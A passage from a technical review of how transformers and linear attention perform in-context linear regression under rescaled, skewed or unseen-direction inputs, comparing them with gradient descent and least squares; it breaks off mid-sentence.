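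Demir and Doğan analyse an approximation to softmax attention that keeps its normalization. The normalization makes the layer insensitive to a shift in the input mean, which linear attention cannot handle. A change of covariance still causes errors, because the stored matrix fits the training inputs. They propose adjusting the attention temperature $\tau$, which divides the scores before the softmax. If the training inputs have covariance $I$ and the test inputs have covariance $s^2 I$, the best temperature on long prompts is $s^2$, which cancels the error completely. They set the layer's weights by a formula that approximates ridge regression instead of training them, so the analysis describes a plausible layer, but not necessarily the one training would produce.

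A single temperature cannot correct an uneven covariance. For $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1/4)$, Demir and Doğan's formula gives a best temperature of about 3.99 on long prompts. Using it lowers the relative error from 8.5 to about 0.05, but it also lowers the estimate of the second weight from 25% of its true value to 6%. The average error barely reflects this drop because queries are small in that direction.

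A softmax layer can store more than the covariance. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer whose training inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors. The layer learns to find examples with the same input as the query and copy their label. Replacing these vectors with another perpendicular set that spans the same space leaves the second-moment matrix unchanged, and a small rotation of this kind does little harm. But if one of the new vectors points along the average of the old ones, a query equal to that vector gives every example the same attention score, and the layer does no better than guessing. A linear attention layer would predict as well as before, because $S$ is the same.

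## Deeper linear attention and gradient descent under the same shifts

A single layer of linear attention fails on rescaled inputs, and so does gradient descent if it keeps the step size that worked in training. Von Oswald and colleagues compared trained models of increasing depth with this form of gradient descent, and the performance of the two mostly deteriorated together.

### How one layer performs one gradient step

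Their construction changes the labels in the prompt and never writes down a weight vector. Each example enters as a vector $(x_i, y_i)$. Its key and query are both $x_i$, its value is $-y_i$ in the label slot, and the output matrix multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The layer then performs

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) = y_j - v_1 \cdot x_j, \qquad v_1 = \eta b.$$

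Here $v_1$ is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero, so each label becomes the error left after that step. The query's label slot starts at zero and ends at $-v_1 \cdot x_q$, the prediction with its sign reversed.

A second layer of the same form takes the second gradient step by working on these remaining errors. For example, take the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ with labels 2 and 0, which come from $w = (1,1)$, and a step size of $\frac12$. The first layer computes $v_1 = (0.5, 0.5)$ and changes the labels to 1 and 0. The second layer adds $(0.25, 0.25)$, bringing the weight vector to $(0.75, 0.75)$. $K$ layers give exactly $K$ steps, as long as the query supplies no keys or values.

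The number of layers does not always equal the number of gradient steps. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied inputs and labels as separate items, a trained two-layer model matched one gradient step, apparently because the first layer joined each input with its label.

### One trained layer outside its training range

The main experiments used prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions. Inputs were uniform on $[-1, 1]$ in every coordinate, and the weight vector was standard normal. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on batches of 2,048 new prompts. They compared it with the construction above, setting its only free parameter, the step size $\eta$, by a line search over 10,000 tasks. On new prompts from the training distribution, the two layers made nearly the same predictions and implicitly computed nearly the same weight vectors.

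By direct calculation, the best single step has $\eta \approx 1.5$ and still leaves a relative error of about 0.5 because there are so few examples.

To test outside the training range, von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs from $[-\alpha, \alpha]$ or multiplied the weight vector by $\alpha$. The trained layer and gradient descent had the same loss at every $\alpha$. Both losses rose steeply with larger inputs, which they attributed to the step size being tuned for $[-1, 1]$. For the same set-up, the formula for one step gives a relative error of 5.0 at $\alpha = 2$. Dividing the step size $\eta$ by 4 would bring the error back to 0.5.

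Their plots show squared error rather than relative error. Doubling the weight vector quadruples the squared error but leaves the relative error at 0.5, whereas doubling the inputs multiplies the squared error by about 40, so only the change of inputs makes the predictions meaningfully worse.

For a single layer, agreement on larger inputs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying the whole prompt by $\alpha$ multiplies any linear attention layer's prediction by $\alpha^3$, so two such layers that agree at $\alpha = 1$ must agree at every $\alpha$. Scaling only the weight vector is more informative, because a layer with leftover weights outside the construction could respond differently to larger labels.

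Another test replaced the uniform inputs with normal, exponential or Laplace ones, each with probability one third, and then scaled them by $\alpha$. This is a large shift even at $\alpha = 1$, because the normal inputs have three times the training variance and the Laplace inputs have six times. The exponential inputs also have a nonzero mean, which gives $S$ an eigenvalue of around 11 in the direction of the mean, compared with an average eigenvalue of $\frac13$ in training. The trained layer again behaved almost exactly like gradient descent.

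Two further experiments looked at the layer's weights and its update rule. To compare the weights, Von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained ones with the constructed ones. They first applied a single rescaling, because multiplying one of the layer's two weight products by a constant and dividing the other by it does not change what the layer computes. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers, inside and outside the training range. This is better evidence that the two solutions are related than their matching predictions, since averaging two unrelated solutions would usually give a bad one.

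They also applied the trained layer many times in a row, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly. When they multiplied each update by a damping factor of 0.75, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions. With other damping factors, gradient descent did slightly better. The formula predicts the divergence. With $\eta \approx 1.5$, repetition increases the error along any direction whose eigenvalue exceeds about 1.3, and a minority of random prompts have such a direction. The increase is small after one step, but after 50 steps these prompts dominate the average loss. Damping raises the limit to about 1.8, which random prompts hardly ever reach.

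A layer learns to match gradient descent only if it trains on enough different tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer repeatedly on the same 128 tasks, it did not align with gradient descent, but training on more than 2,048 tasks gave almost perfect alignment.

Softmax and layer normalization make the match with gradient descent weaker. A single softmax head could not achieve a loss as low as that of one gradient step. A second head helped considerably, because it can subtract the constant offset that the softmax introduces. The two-headed layer also resembled gradient descent outside the training range.

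Layer normalization made the model worse than gradient descent on training inputs but better on much larger ones. The reason can be seen in a single layer, where multiplying an example's input and label by $s$ leaves its normalized version unchanged. The prediction therefore stays constant while the correct answer grows in proportion to $s$. If the layer were accurate at $s = 1$, its relative error would be $(1 - 1/s)^2$, which is 0.44 at $s = 3$, compared with 64 for a layer without normalization. Large errors would instead occur on small inputs, with an error of 9 at $s = \frac14$.

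### GD++ and the match in deeper models

Trained models with several layers of linear attention do better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ describes them more closely. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer of GD++ transforms all the inputs, including the query:

$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_i.$$

One attention head can do both at once if its values include the inputs as well as the labels. Like $\eta$, $\gamma$ is a learned constant.

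The transformation speeds up the later steps by making the variance more even across directions. It replaces each eigenvalue $m$ of $X^\top X$ with $m(1 - \gamma m)^2$. For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues measured eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, and a trained two-layer model had learned $\gamma \approx 0.099$. With this $\gamma$, an eigenvalue of 0.097 barely changes, one of 7.7 falls to 0.43, and none in the range ends up above 1.5. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest drops from about 80 to 16, so gradient descent needs fewer steps.

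GD++ matched a two-layer model with shared weights almost perfectly, in training and on shifted inputs. To match a five-layer model with separate weights closely in training, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten constants in all. They saw a similar resemblance in a ten-layer model with shared weights and in a twelve-layer model with four heads per layer and MLPs.

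GD++ is not robust to larger inputs either, because $\gamma$ is fixed, as $\eta$ is. Doubling the inputs in the example above turns the eigenvalue of 7.7 into 31, which the transformation raises to about 130. The transformation makes these models more accurate in training, but it also makes them deteriorate faster on large inputs. For large $s$, the relative error grows as $s^{16}$ after two steps of GD++, compared with $s^8$ after two plain gradient steps.

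The evidence that trained models match gradient descent gets weaker with depth. Far from the training range, the deeper models with separate weights followed GD++ less closely, especially on the normal, exponential and Laplace inputs. Averaging the weights, which had worked well for one layer, raised the loss of the five-layer model, and von Oswald and colleagues left the search for a better correction to future work. In models with more than two layers, they also clipped every value to $[-10, 10]$ after each layer because training was otherwise unstable, and they did the same to gradient descent. Clipping caps both losses, so it accounts for some of the agreement at large $\alpha$.

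### How depth changes the error on a new covariance

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a model with $L$ layers trained on a single input covariance $\Sigma$. In its simplified model, all layers share one matrix and leave the inputs unchanged, which excludes GD++. When prompts are very long and free of noise, training this model makes every layer take a gradient step with preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$.

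With long prompts, one such step already recovers $w$ on the training distribution, so more layers don't reduce the error there. They do help on that distribution when prompts are short. For $\Sigma = I$, 40 examples and 20 dimensions, the relative error falls from 0.34 with one layer to zero as the number of layers grows.

On test inputs with covariance $\Sigma'$, each layer multiplies the remaining error in the weight vector by $I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$. After $L$ layers, with $w$ drawn from $N(0, I)$,

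$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(D^L)^\top\, \Sigma'\, D^L\right]}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma'}, \qquad D = I - \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'.$$

If $\Sigma'$ and $\Sigma$ have the same eigenvectors, only the ratio of test variance to training variance matters in each direction. As in gradient descent with a fixed step size, the error shrinks with every layer if this ratio is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. Multiplying all inputs by $s$ makes the ratio $s^2$ in every direction and the relative error $(1 - s^2)^{2L}$.

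| Input scale s | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.037 | 0.0003 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 210 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 59,000 | about 10¹¹ |

A deeper model therefore handles small and slightly enlarged inputs better, but handles inputs beyond $s = \sqrt2$ much worse.

An uneven change of variance can have both effects at once. In the earlier example, with $\Sigma = I$ and test covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4, \frac14)$, five layers recover 76% of the second weight, compared with 25% for one layer. But the error in the first weight triples in size with every layer, so the relative error rises from 8.5 with one layer to 76 with two and about 56,000 with five.

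Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula's implication by gradually rotating the test covariance away from $\Sigma$. Rotation changes the directions in which the inputs vary but keeps the variances the same, so the inputs are no larger on average than in training. The loss still rose with the rotation angle at every depth.

In two dimensions, if one training direction has four times the variance of the other, the larger eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$ reaches 2 at a rotation of 28 degrees. Beyond that angle, adding layers eventually makes the error grow. If the variances differ by a factor of 100, as they easily can in real data, a rotation of about 4 degrees is enough. Queries in the low-variance direction were tiny in training, so the stored inverse multiplies that direction by a large number, and even a small rotation moves a good deal of variance into it.

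The formula describes a fully trained model, but low-variance directions take very long to learn. In the limit of many layers, a direction with a tenth of the variance takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same stage of training, if the weights are equally large in every direction. If training stops earlier, the model takes smaller steps in these directions than $\Sigma^{-1}$ would give. It is less accurate there, but it can also tolerate a larger increase in variance before it diverges.

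Other theoretical work supports the stored inverse in deeper models, though mostly for layers that share weights. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, prove that the loss is lowest when each repetition of the layer takes a gradient step with a preconditioner close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Their theorem requires extremely long prompts: more than 600 million examples for two repetitions in ten dimensions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that their bound on the loss is no better than that of a single gradient step, and proves a stronger bound under which two or more repetitions beat one.

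On shorter prompts, the best shared preconditioner is not always close to an ordinary one. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) solves the case of two layers in two dimensions and finds that with 15 or more examples, the best preconditioner also rotates the gradient. For softmax attention, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* derives the correspondence between layers and gradient steps in the limit of long prompts, using hand-set weights.

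### Whether other weights could make depth more robust

The errors in the table explode because every layer repeats the same step. Layers with different step sizes can cover a wider range of variances. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention can run Chebyshev iteration, a form of gradient descent whose step sizes follow a schedule computed in advance. The number of layers it needs for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Covering inputs from three times smaller to three times larger would then take about nine times as many layers, instead of 81 times as many. Training on one covariance with long prompts doesn't favor such a schedule, since a single step already has zero error.

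No choice of weights works at every scale. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for any noise-free regression problem and any linear attention model with $L$ layers, multiplying the example inputs and labels by some factor between 1 and $2^L$ makes the prediction wrong by at least 25%. If the layers leave the inputs unchanged, as in plain gradient descent, such a factor exists between 1 and $36L^2$, a narrower range when $L \geq 13$. With the query held fixed, the right answer is the same at every scale. But the prediction is a polynomial in the scale and equals zero when the scale is zero, so it can stay close to the right answer only over a limited range. More layers raise the polynomial's degree and allow a wider range.

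Gatmiry and colleagues construct training distributions on which a deep model with separate weights for each layer has zero error, yet the model fails on test distributions that differ from them by an amount that shrinks exponentially with depth. For example, a two-layer model trained only on inputs with covariance $I$ or $4I$ can use step sizes of 1 and $\frac14$. It then has zero error on long prompts of both types, because one of the two steps removes the error. At covariance $9I$, the two steps multiply the error in the weight vector by $-8$ and $-1.25$, so it becomes ten times as large as $w$. With more layers, the polynomial that multiplies the error can pass through zero at more training values and still be very steep between or beyond them.

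Sharing one set of weights across the layers prevents this kind of fit, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove that it makes the model robust if large eigenvalues are common enough in training. The benefit may be smaller in full transformers. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) tests them with shared and separate weights on skewed, noisy and rescaled prompts, and attributes the shared-weight model's behaviour to a bias toward simpler solutions rather than to having learned the true regression algorithm.

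## Full transformers on rescaled and unevenly scaled inputs

The formula for linear attention predicts that a twelve-layer model trained on one covariance will have a relative error of about 10¹¹ when all inputs double in size. The 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of at most 0.043 on the same shift. Softmax, layer normalization and MLPs clearly change how a model responds to scale, but the model is still more sensitive to scale than least squares.

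### Multiplying all inputs

Garg and colleagues multiplied every input in the test prompt, including the query, by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the model's error was 0.0006 at the original scale, 0.30 at 1/3, 0.013 at 1/2, 0.043 at 2 and 0.58 at 3.

How bad these numbers are depends on what the errors were divided by. Garg and colleagues define the error as squared error divided by $d$, which equals relative error only at $s = 1$. If they used this divisor throughout, the reported numbers must also be divided by $s^2$ to give relative errors. If they already divided by $s^2$, no further correction is needed.

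| Input scale s | Reported error | Relative error if the divisor was always d | One layer of linear attention, same prompts | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.064 | 42 | 0 |

If their definition is read literally, small inputs hurt accuracy the most, and the model does worse than always predicting zero when inputs are a third of their usual size. On the other reading, large inputs hurt accuracy more. On both readings, doubling the inputs raises the error at least 18-fold, but the model is still far more accurate than linear attention on large inputs.

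The size of the labels explains little of this error. Tripling the weight vector makes the labels as large as tripling the inputs does, but it gave an error of only 0.028, about a twentieth of the 0.58 from tripling the inputs. At a factor of 1/3, scaling the weight vector gave an error of 0.0012, about 1/250 of the 0.30 from scaling the inputs. These comparisons hold on both readings, because the labels are the same size in each pair.

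The errors also don't fit plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.08 to converge on typical prompts at $s = 3$. Twelve such steps would leave a relative error of at least 0.15 on training prompts, where the transformer's error was 0.0006. The errors don't fit Newton's iteration either, because its error rises sharply almost immediately beyond its limit, while the transformer's error rises much more gradually.

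How a trained model responds to rescaled inputs seems to depend largely on chance. Garg and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds for each of several dimensions. The models' performance on rescaled inputs varied widely even at $d = 10$, although their performance on training prompts varied little. Larger models, with 6 and then 12 layers instead of 3, had lower error on most other shifts, sometimes considerably lower, but there was no clear trend on rescaled inputs. The exact figures in the table therefore describe one trained model and may not hold for another.

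### Uneven inputs at the usual average length

In their other tests, Garg and colleagues kept the average squared length of the inputs at its training value and changed only the shape of their distribution. In one test, the variances along 20 randomly oriented directions were proportional to $1, \frac14, \frac19, \ldots, \frac{1}{400}$. After normalization, the strongest direction had 12.5 times its training variance and 63% of the total, while the weakest had 3% of its training variance.

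The model's error matched that of least squares up to ten examples, including a steep early drop. It then levelled off, while the error of least squares goes to zero at 20 examples. In most cases the model still had less than half the error of a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the labels of the examples closest to the query. A single layer of linear attention trained on long prompts would have a relative error of about 84 here, almost all of it from the strongest direction.

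The plateau is low partly because of how error is measured. The ten weakest directions together hold only 2.9% of the variance, so ignoring them would add just 0.029 to a model's relative error. A model can therefore score well on skewed inputs while estimating many of the weights poorly. Queries concentrated in the weak directions would be a harder test.

Another test used examples from a single orthant, a region where each coordinate has a fixed sign. Garg and colleagues chose the signs at random for each prompt and drew the query from the usual normal distribution, so the query almost always fell in a different orthant. The errors were 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, against 0.02 and 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. They took this to rule out nearest-neighbour search, whose error would have risen much more without examples near the query.

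This is also a severe test of covariance shift, because inputs from one orthant have a large nonzero mean. Their second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue of about 13 along the mean and 0.36 in every other direction. On long prompts, one layer of linear attention would have a relative error of about 7.7, and repeated gradient steps with a step size suited to the training inputs would diverge. The transformer's error of 0.004 is therefore strong evidence that this model does not use a fixed gradient step, at least in its plain form.

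Average length seems to matter more to the full transformer than shape. Drawing inputs from a single orthant made their second moment along one direction 13 times its usual size but did little harm. Tripling inputs in every direction did much more harm, although it made second moments only nine times their usual size. One possible reason is that each input from a single orthant, taken alone, is indistinguishable from a training input, and only the collection is unusual. The embedding, normalization and MLP process one position at a time, so they receive vectors like those in training at least until attention combines positions in the first layer. Rescaling makes each vector unusual on its own. Skewed inputs fall in between, since their squared length has the usual average but varies much more from one input to the next. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

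### Changing only the query

Rescaling only the query does not affect the relative error of least squares or the gradient methods, but for the full transformer this holds only over a limited range. Garg and colleagues found that the error grew little when they enlarged the query up to twofold or shrank it up to sixteenfold, and rose slowly beyond that. This result may overstate the transformer's tolerance of small queries, because absolute error shrinks with the query even for a model that always predicts zero. At a sixteenth of the usual query size, that model's squared error is 256 times smaller than at the usual size.

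The model also did well when the query repeated one of the example inputs, whose label was already in the prompt. Its error was 0.001 after 10 or 20 examples and 0.0005 after 40. By comparison, even least squares has an expected error of 0.5 with 10 examples and a new query.

These results explain why Garg and colleagues called their model quite robust while Zhang and colleagues cited the same paper for a failure. The model tolerates a moderately rescaled query, a change of orthant and, mostly, a skewed covariance. It tolerates a twofold change in the size of all inputs less well, and a threefold change poorly.

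### GPT-2 models on random covariances

Zhang and colleagues used the procedure of Garg and colleagues to train six GPT-2-type models, again in 20 dimensions, one for each combination of training prompt length (40, 70 or 100 examples) and type of input covariance. The covariance was either always the identity or a new diagonal matrix for each prompt, with each variance drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They tested all six models on the identity covariance and on random diagonal covariances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which correspond to input scales of 1, 2 and 3.

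The transformers trained on the identity covariance still worked on random covariances at the original scale. This is a considerable shift, because the largest of 20 exponential variances averages 3.6 and the smallest 0.05. A single layer of linear attention trained on the identity would fail on these covariances, with a relative error of 3 on long prompts. But the identity-trained transformers failed when the covariance was 4 or 9 times larger.

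Training on random covariances improved the predictions at the larger scales, and longer training prompts also helped. At a factor of 9, these models still did not match least squares. They were nevertheless better than one layer of linear attention with the same training, whose relative error on long prompts is 0.33, 6.3 and 43 at the three scales by Zhang and colleagues' formula. (All the models also had a spike in error on prompts longer than those in training.)

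The larger test covariances change both the scale and the evenness of the inputs. At a factor of 4, the inputs are twice as large and very uneven, with an average largest variance of about 14. Garg and colleagues' model, which was tested on doubled inputs without the unevenness, had an error of 0.043 or less. The combination may be harder than either change alone, but these experiments cannot separate the two because no test prompt had a uniformly enlarged covariance.

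The random training covariances varied a lot in shape but little in overall scale. The sum of 20 independent exponential variances has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so typical input lengths differed by only about 11% between prompts. Inputs three times larger were still far outside the training range. The remaining error at a factor of 9 therefore shows that training on varied shapes did not make the models fully insensitive to scale, but it is little evidence of what training on varied scales would do.

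### Predictions that level off

A full transformer can also fail by making predictions that are too small. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2025), in *Re-examining Learning Linear Functions in Context*, found that predictions for linear functions eventually stop following the correct answer and level off at finite limits, which they called boundary values. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found the same limits for polynomials of degree 1 to 6 and looked for their cause.

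They used a 12-layer model with 8 heads, the same size as Garg and colleagues' model, but with a single input variable. For degree 1, the function is a line $y = a + bx$, and training draws $a$, $b$ and $x$ uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. Two noise-free examples with different inputs determine the line. As inputs moved beyond the training range, the predictions flattened at an upper or lower limit, regardless of the examples in the prompt.

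Most of the numerical results come from tests with larger coefficients and inputs kept in $[-1, 1]$. When $a$ and $b$ ranged over $[-\sigma, \sigma]$, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.04 at 2, 0.62 at 3 and 27 at 10. The average squared answer is $4\sigma^2/9$, so the relative errors are about 0.00002, 0.02, 0.16 and 0.61. Naim and colleagues call this a cliff. The relative error rises steeply at first, then more slowly as it approaches 1, as it must if the predictions stay bounded while the answers keep growing.

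Naim and colleagues argue that a model running gradient descent would not collapse so abruptly under a moderate change of scale. This holds for larger coefficients, because the predictions of gradient descent started from zero grow in proportion to them, but with larger inputs, gradient descent with a fixed step size can diverge just as suddenly. For larger inputs, the levelling-off of the model's predictions is better evidence against gradient descent, because diverging steps would produce huge predictions.

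They also tested nonlinear functions of ten variables, widening the range of every input coordinate from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-\sigma, \sigma]$. The normalized error rose in a similar way. This result is less clear-cut than a failure on linear functions, because a nonlinear function can behave quite differently over a wider range and there is no simple exact method to compare against.

### Why the output has a limit

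Naim and colleagues trace the limit to the layer normalization just before the output. For a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number $\gamma_i$ and adds another, $\beta_i$. The length of the result cannot exceed

$$\max_i |\gamma_i| \,\sqrt{n} + \lVert \beta \rVert,$$

regardless of $z$. The prediction is a fixed continuous function of this vector, here essentially a dot product, so it cannot exceed some constant $B$. No such model can fit even one non-constant line over all possible inputs.

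A toy example shows how the limit can affect predictions well before they reach it. Suppose that the final vector stores the answer $p$ in one entry and that the other entries have a fixed combined length $C$. Ignoring the mean, normalization turns $p$ into a multiple of

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + C^2}}.$$

This is nearly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is much smaller than $C$. If the output weight is right for small answers, the prediction is 11% too small at $p = C/2$, 29% too small at $p = C$ and 68% too small at $p = 3C$. A trained network may correct part of this error in its earlier layers, but training only favors that correction for answers of the size that occur in training.

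Removing the final normalization did not solve the problem. When Naim and colleagues removed it from a trained model, the mean squared error rose to 434 even on training prompts, because the output weights had been fitted to normalized vectors. A model trained from scratch without it was very accurate in training and had no hard limit on its output, but its error on larger coefficients grew almost as before, to 0.63 at $\sigma = 3$ and 36 at $\sigma = 10$. The output limit imposed by normalization explains why predictions must eventually level off, but it does not account for most of the error.

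The bound also cannot explain most of Garg and colleagues' result at $s = 3$. Tripling the weight vector makes the answers as large as tripling the inputs does, but it did less damage, so the size of the answers is not the main problem.

### Softmax at unfamiliar scales

Scaling up the inputs can make softmax attention put nearly all its weight on one example. An attention score is a dot product of two vectors, so multiplying both by $s$ multiplies the score by $s^2$. If two examples have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 2.7 times as much weight as the second. At $s = 3$ the scores are 9 and 0, and the ratio is about 8,100. The output is then nearly a copy of the first example's value, but regression needs information from all the examples.

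In GPT-2, layer normalization comes before each attention step and prevents the attention scores from growing without limit, but the scores still depend on scale. The vector at each position contains the embedded input, which grows with $s$, and a learned position vector, which does not. Suppose the two are perpendicular and have equal length in training. The input then accounts for half of the vector's squared length at $s = 1$, 90% at $s = 3$ and 10% at $s = \frac13$. Normalization fixes the total length but not these proportions. Very large inputs therefore push the scores towards a fixed pattern, while very small inputs contribute almost nothing compared with the position vector. This could explain why Garg and colleagues' model had trouble both when inputs were scaled up and when they were scaled down.

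Naim and colleagues measured attention when only the query leaves the training range. They computed an effective number of attended positions, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$. This number equals the prompt length if the weights are uniform and 1 if all the weight is on one position. In the first layer of the degree-1 model, it fell to about 1.8 on average when queries ranged over $[-9, 9]$. They also analyzed very large queries and found that the main part of the attention output depends on the query and the learned weights but not on the examples. This would explain why predictions settle at the same limits on different prompts.

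Concentrated attention may be a symptom of the failure as well as a cause. Naim and colleagues flattened the attention weights of a trained model, but the errors outside the training range remained, and strong flattening made them worse at large shifts. Models trained from the start with flatter attention failed in the same way, as did models with linear attention or another replacement for softmax, and models without MLPs. No single component that they removed explained the whole failure.

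### Adjusting the attention temperature

Demir and Doğan are more optimistic about changing the attention temperature, the divisor of the attention scores. In their simplified softmax layer, the part of the output that depends on the query is inversely proportional to the temperature, so the temperature acts like a step size. The best temperature on long prompts was $s^2$. For prompts of $M$ examples without label noise, their formula gives a value close to

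$$\tau = s^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{M}\right).$$

The best temperature changes by a factor of $s^2$ from its value at $s = 1$, at every prompt length. This correction adjusts the fixed gradient step to suit the new scale.

The formula requires knowing the test distribution, but Demir and Doğan also derive a rule of thumb that does not. The best temperature should be roughly proportional to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean, and both can be measured on the prompts. In simulations with 50-dimensional inputs, the best temperature brought their simplified layer back close to the best possible linear predictor after the input covariance changed. They report that regression experiments with GPT-2 also support the theory.

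Naim and colleagues' negative result does not necessarily contradict this. According to the formula, the temperature should hardly change for larger coefficients, which make up much of their testing, and should not change at all if there is no noise. Depth is a further complication because later normalization steps in a GPT-2-type model partly undo any change in the size of an attention layer's output, so the temperature no longer works as a simple step size.

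Demir and Doğan's theory covers only a single layer, but they also tested Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on science questions, and adjusting the temperature improved its accuracy. The shift in that experiment consisted of wrong labels in the examples, not changed inputs, so the result doesn't show whether the same adjustment helps a large language model under covariate shift.

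### Division by layer normalization

Layer normalization can also help, because it divides by a quantity computed from the prompt, which linear attention cannot do. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses layer normalization to supply the missing division for a line with one input variable. The least squares prediction at a query $u$ is

$$\bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x),$$

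where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels.

The construction has two layers and four numbers per position. The first layer subtracts the averages. One attention head in the second layer writes $V$ and $-V$ into two of the four slots, and another writes a tiny multiple of $C(u - \bar x)$ and its negative into the other two. The four numbers have a mean of zero, and their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt 2$ because the second pair is tiny. Layer normalization divides all four by this standard deviation, which turns the second pair into tiny multiples of $\frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x)$. A large output weight then scales them back up to the right size.

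Multiplying the inputs by $s$, with the labels changing accordingly, multiplies both $V$ and $C$ by $s^2$. Their ratio stays the same, so a network with these weights should remain accurate over a wide range of input scales. Very large inputs would eventually make the tiny entries too big for the approximation to hold. For very small inputs, the small constant that software adds to avoid division by zero would no longer be negligible.

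Training produced this solution in only some of ten runs. Each run used prompts with 50 standard normal inputs, the exact least squares prediction as the target, and a penalty on large input and output weights. If the second normalization divides by $V$, the reciprocal of its standard deviation should correlate strongly with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two runs and ranged from about zero to 0.73 in the other eight. The run with the lowest test error had a correlation of only 0.51.

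The network could fit the training prompts well without learning true division. With 50 standard normal inputs, $V$ usually stays within about 20% of 1, and a low-degree polynomial approximates $1/V$ well over that range. Two networks with equally small training errors could therefore respond very differently to inputs three times larger. The experiment did not include rescaled inputs, so it does not show whether the two high-correlation runs would have been more robust than the rest.

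It is also unclear how much of this carries over to GPT-2-type models. The construction normalizes the output of each attention layer, whereas GPT-2 normalizes the input, so GPT-2 would need its weights arranged differently to perform a similar division. A single division also corrects only the overall scale, as an adaptive step size does, so a full transformer would have to combine several divisions with its other layers to match least squares on unevenly scaled inputs.

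## Inputs from directions absent in training

A harder test than rescaling or skewing inputs, which still vary along training directions, is to use inputs along directions in which no training input had any component. Least squares handles these directions as well as any others because its formula contains no constant tied to a particular direction. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found that GPT-2-type transformers fail on such inputs.

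### Training on half of the input space

Hill and colleagues used the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues, with 20 input dimensions and prompts of 40 examples. They projected every training input, including the query, onto one random 10-dimensional subspace. The weight vector $w$ still varied in all 20 dimensions, but only its component in that subspace affected the labels. After 500,000 training steps, they tested the model on inputs from the training subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and from the whole space.

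The transformer predicted well on inputs from the training subspace but much worse on inputs from the orthogonal subspace, and it also failed to generalize to the whole space. Least squares is exact after 10 examples in either subspace and after 20 in the whole space. Hill and colleagues plot the transformer's errors but do not give numerical values. They found similar failures for other subspace sizes, and a model trained with noisy labels also predicted poorly in the orthogonal subspace.

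The orthogonal subspace gives the cleaner test because its inputs have the same average length as the training inputs and are just as evenly spread over ten directions. Inputs from the whole space are about 1.4 times as long, which changes the scale as well. This is probably a minor factor, since Garg and colleagues' model had an error of at most 0.043 when the scale of its inputs doubled. Hill and colleagues describe their shifts as "small, but structured", but the orthogonal test replaces every direction in which the inputs vary, which is about as large as a covariance shift can be without changing the scale.

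They also blended the two subspaces. If $x_\parallel$ is the part of an input inside the training subspace and $x_\perp$ the part outside it, the blended input is

$$t\,x_\parallel + (1-t)\,x_\perp,$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. The error rose gradually as $t$ fell from 1 to 0. The blend also shortens the inputs, to about 71% of their training length at $t = \frac12$, so a little of the increase may come from scale.

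### Least squares on the projected inputs

One possible explanation for the failure is that the model runs least squares without using the inputs' components in the unseen directions. As a control for this, Hill and colleagues projected the blended inputs onto the training subspace, kept the original labels, and ran least squares on the result.

The control makes errors because the labels still depend on $x_\perp$, which the projection has removed. The missing part acts as label noise. With 40 examples, its relative error is

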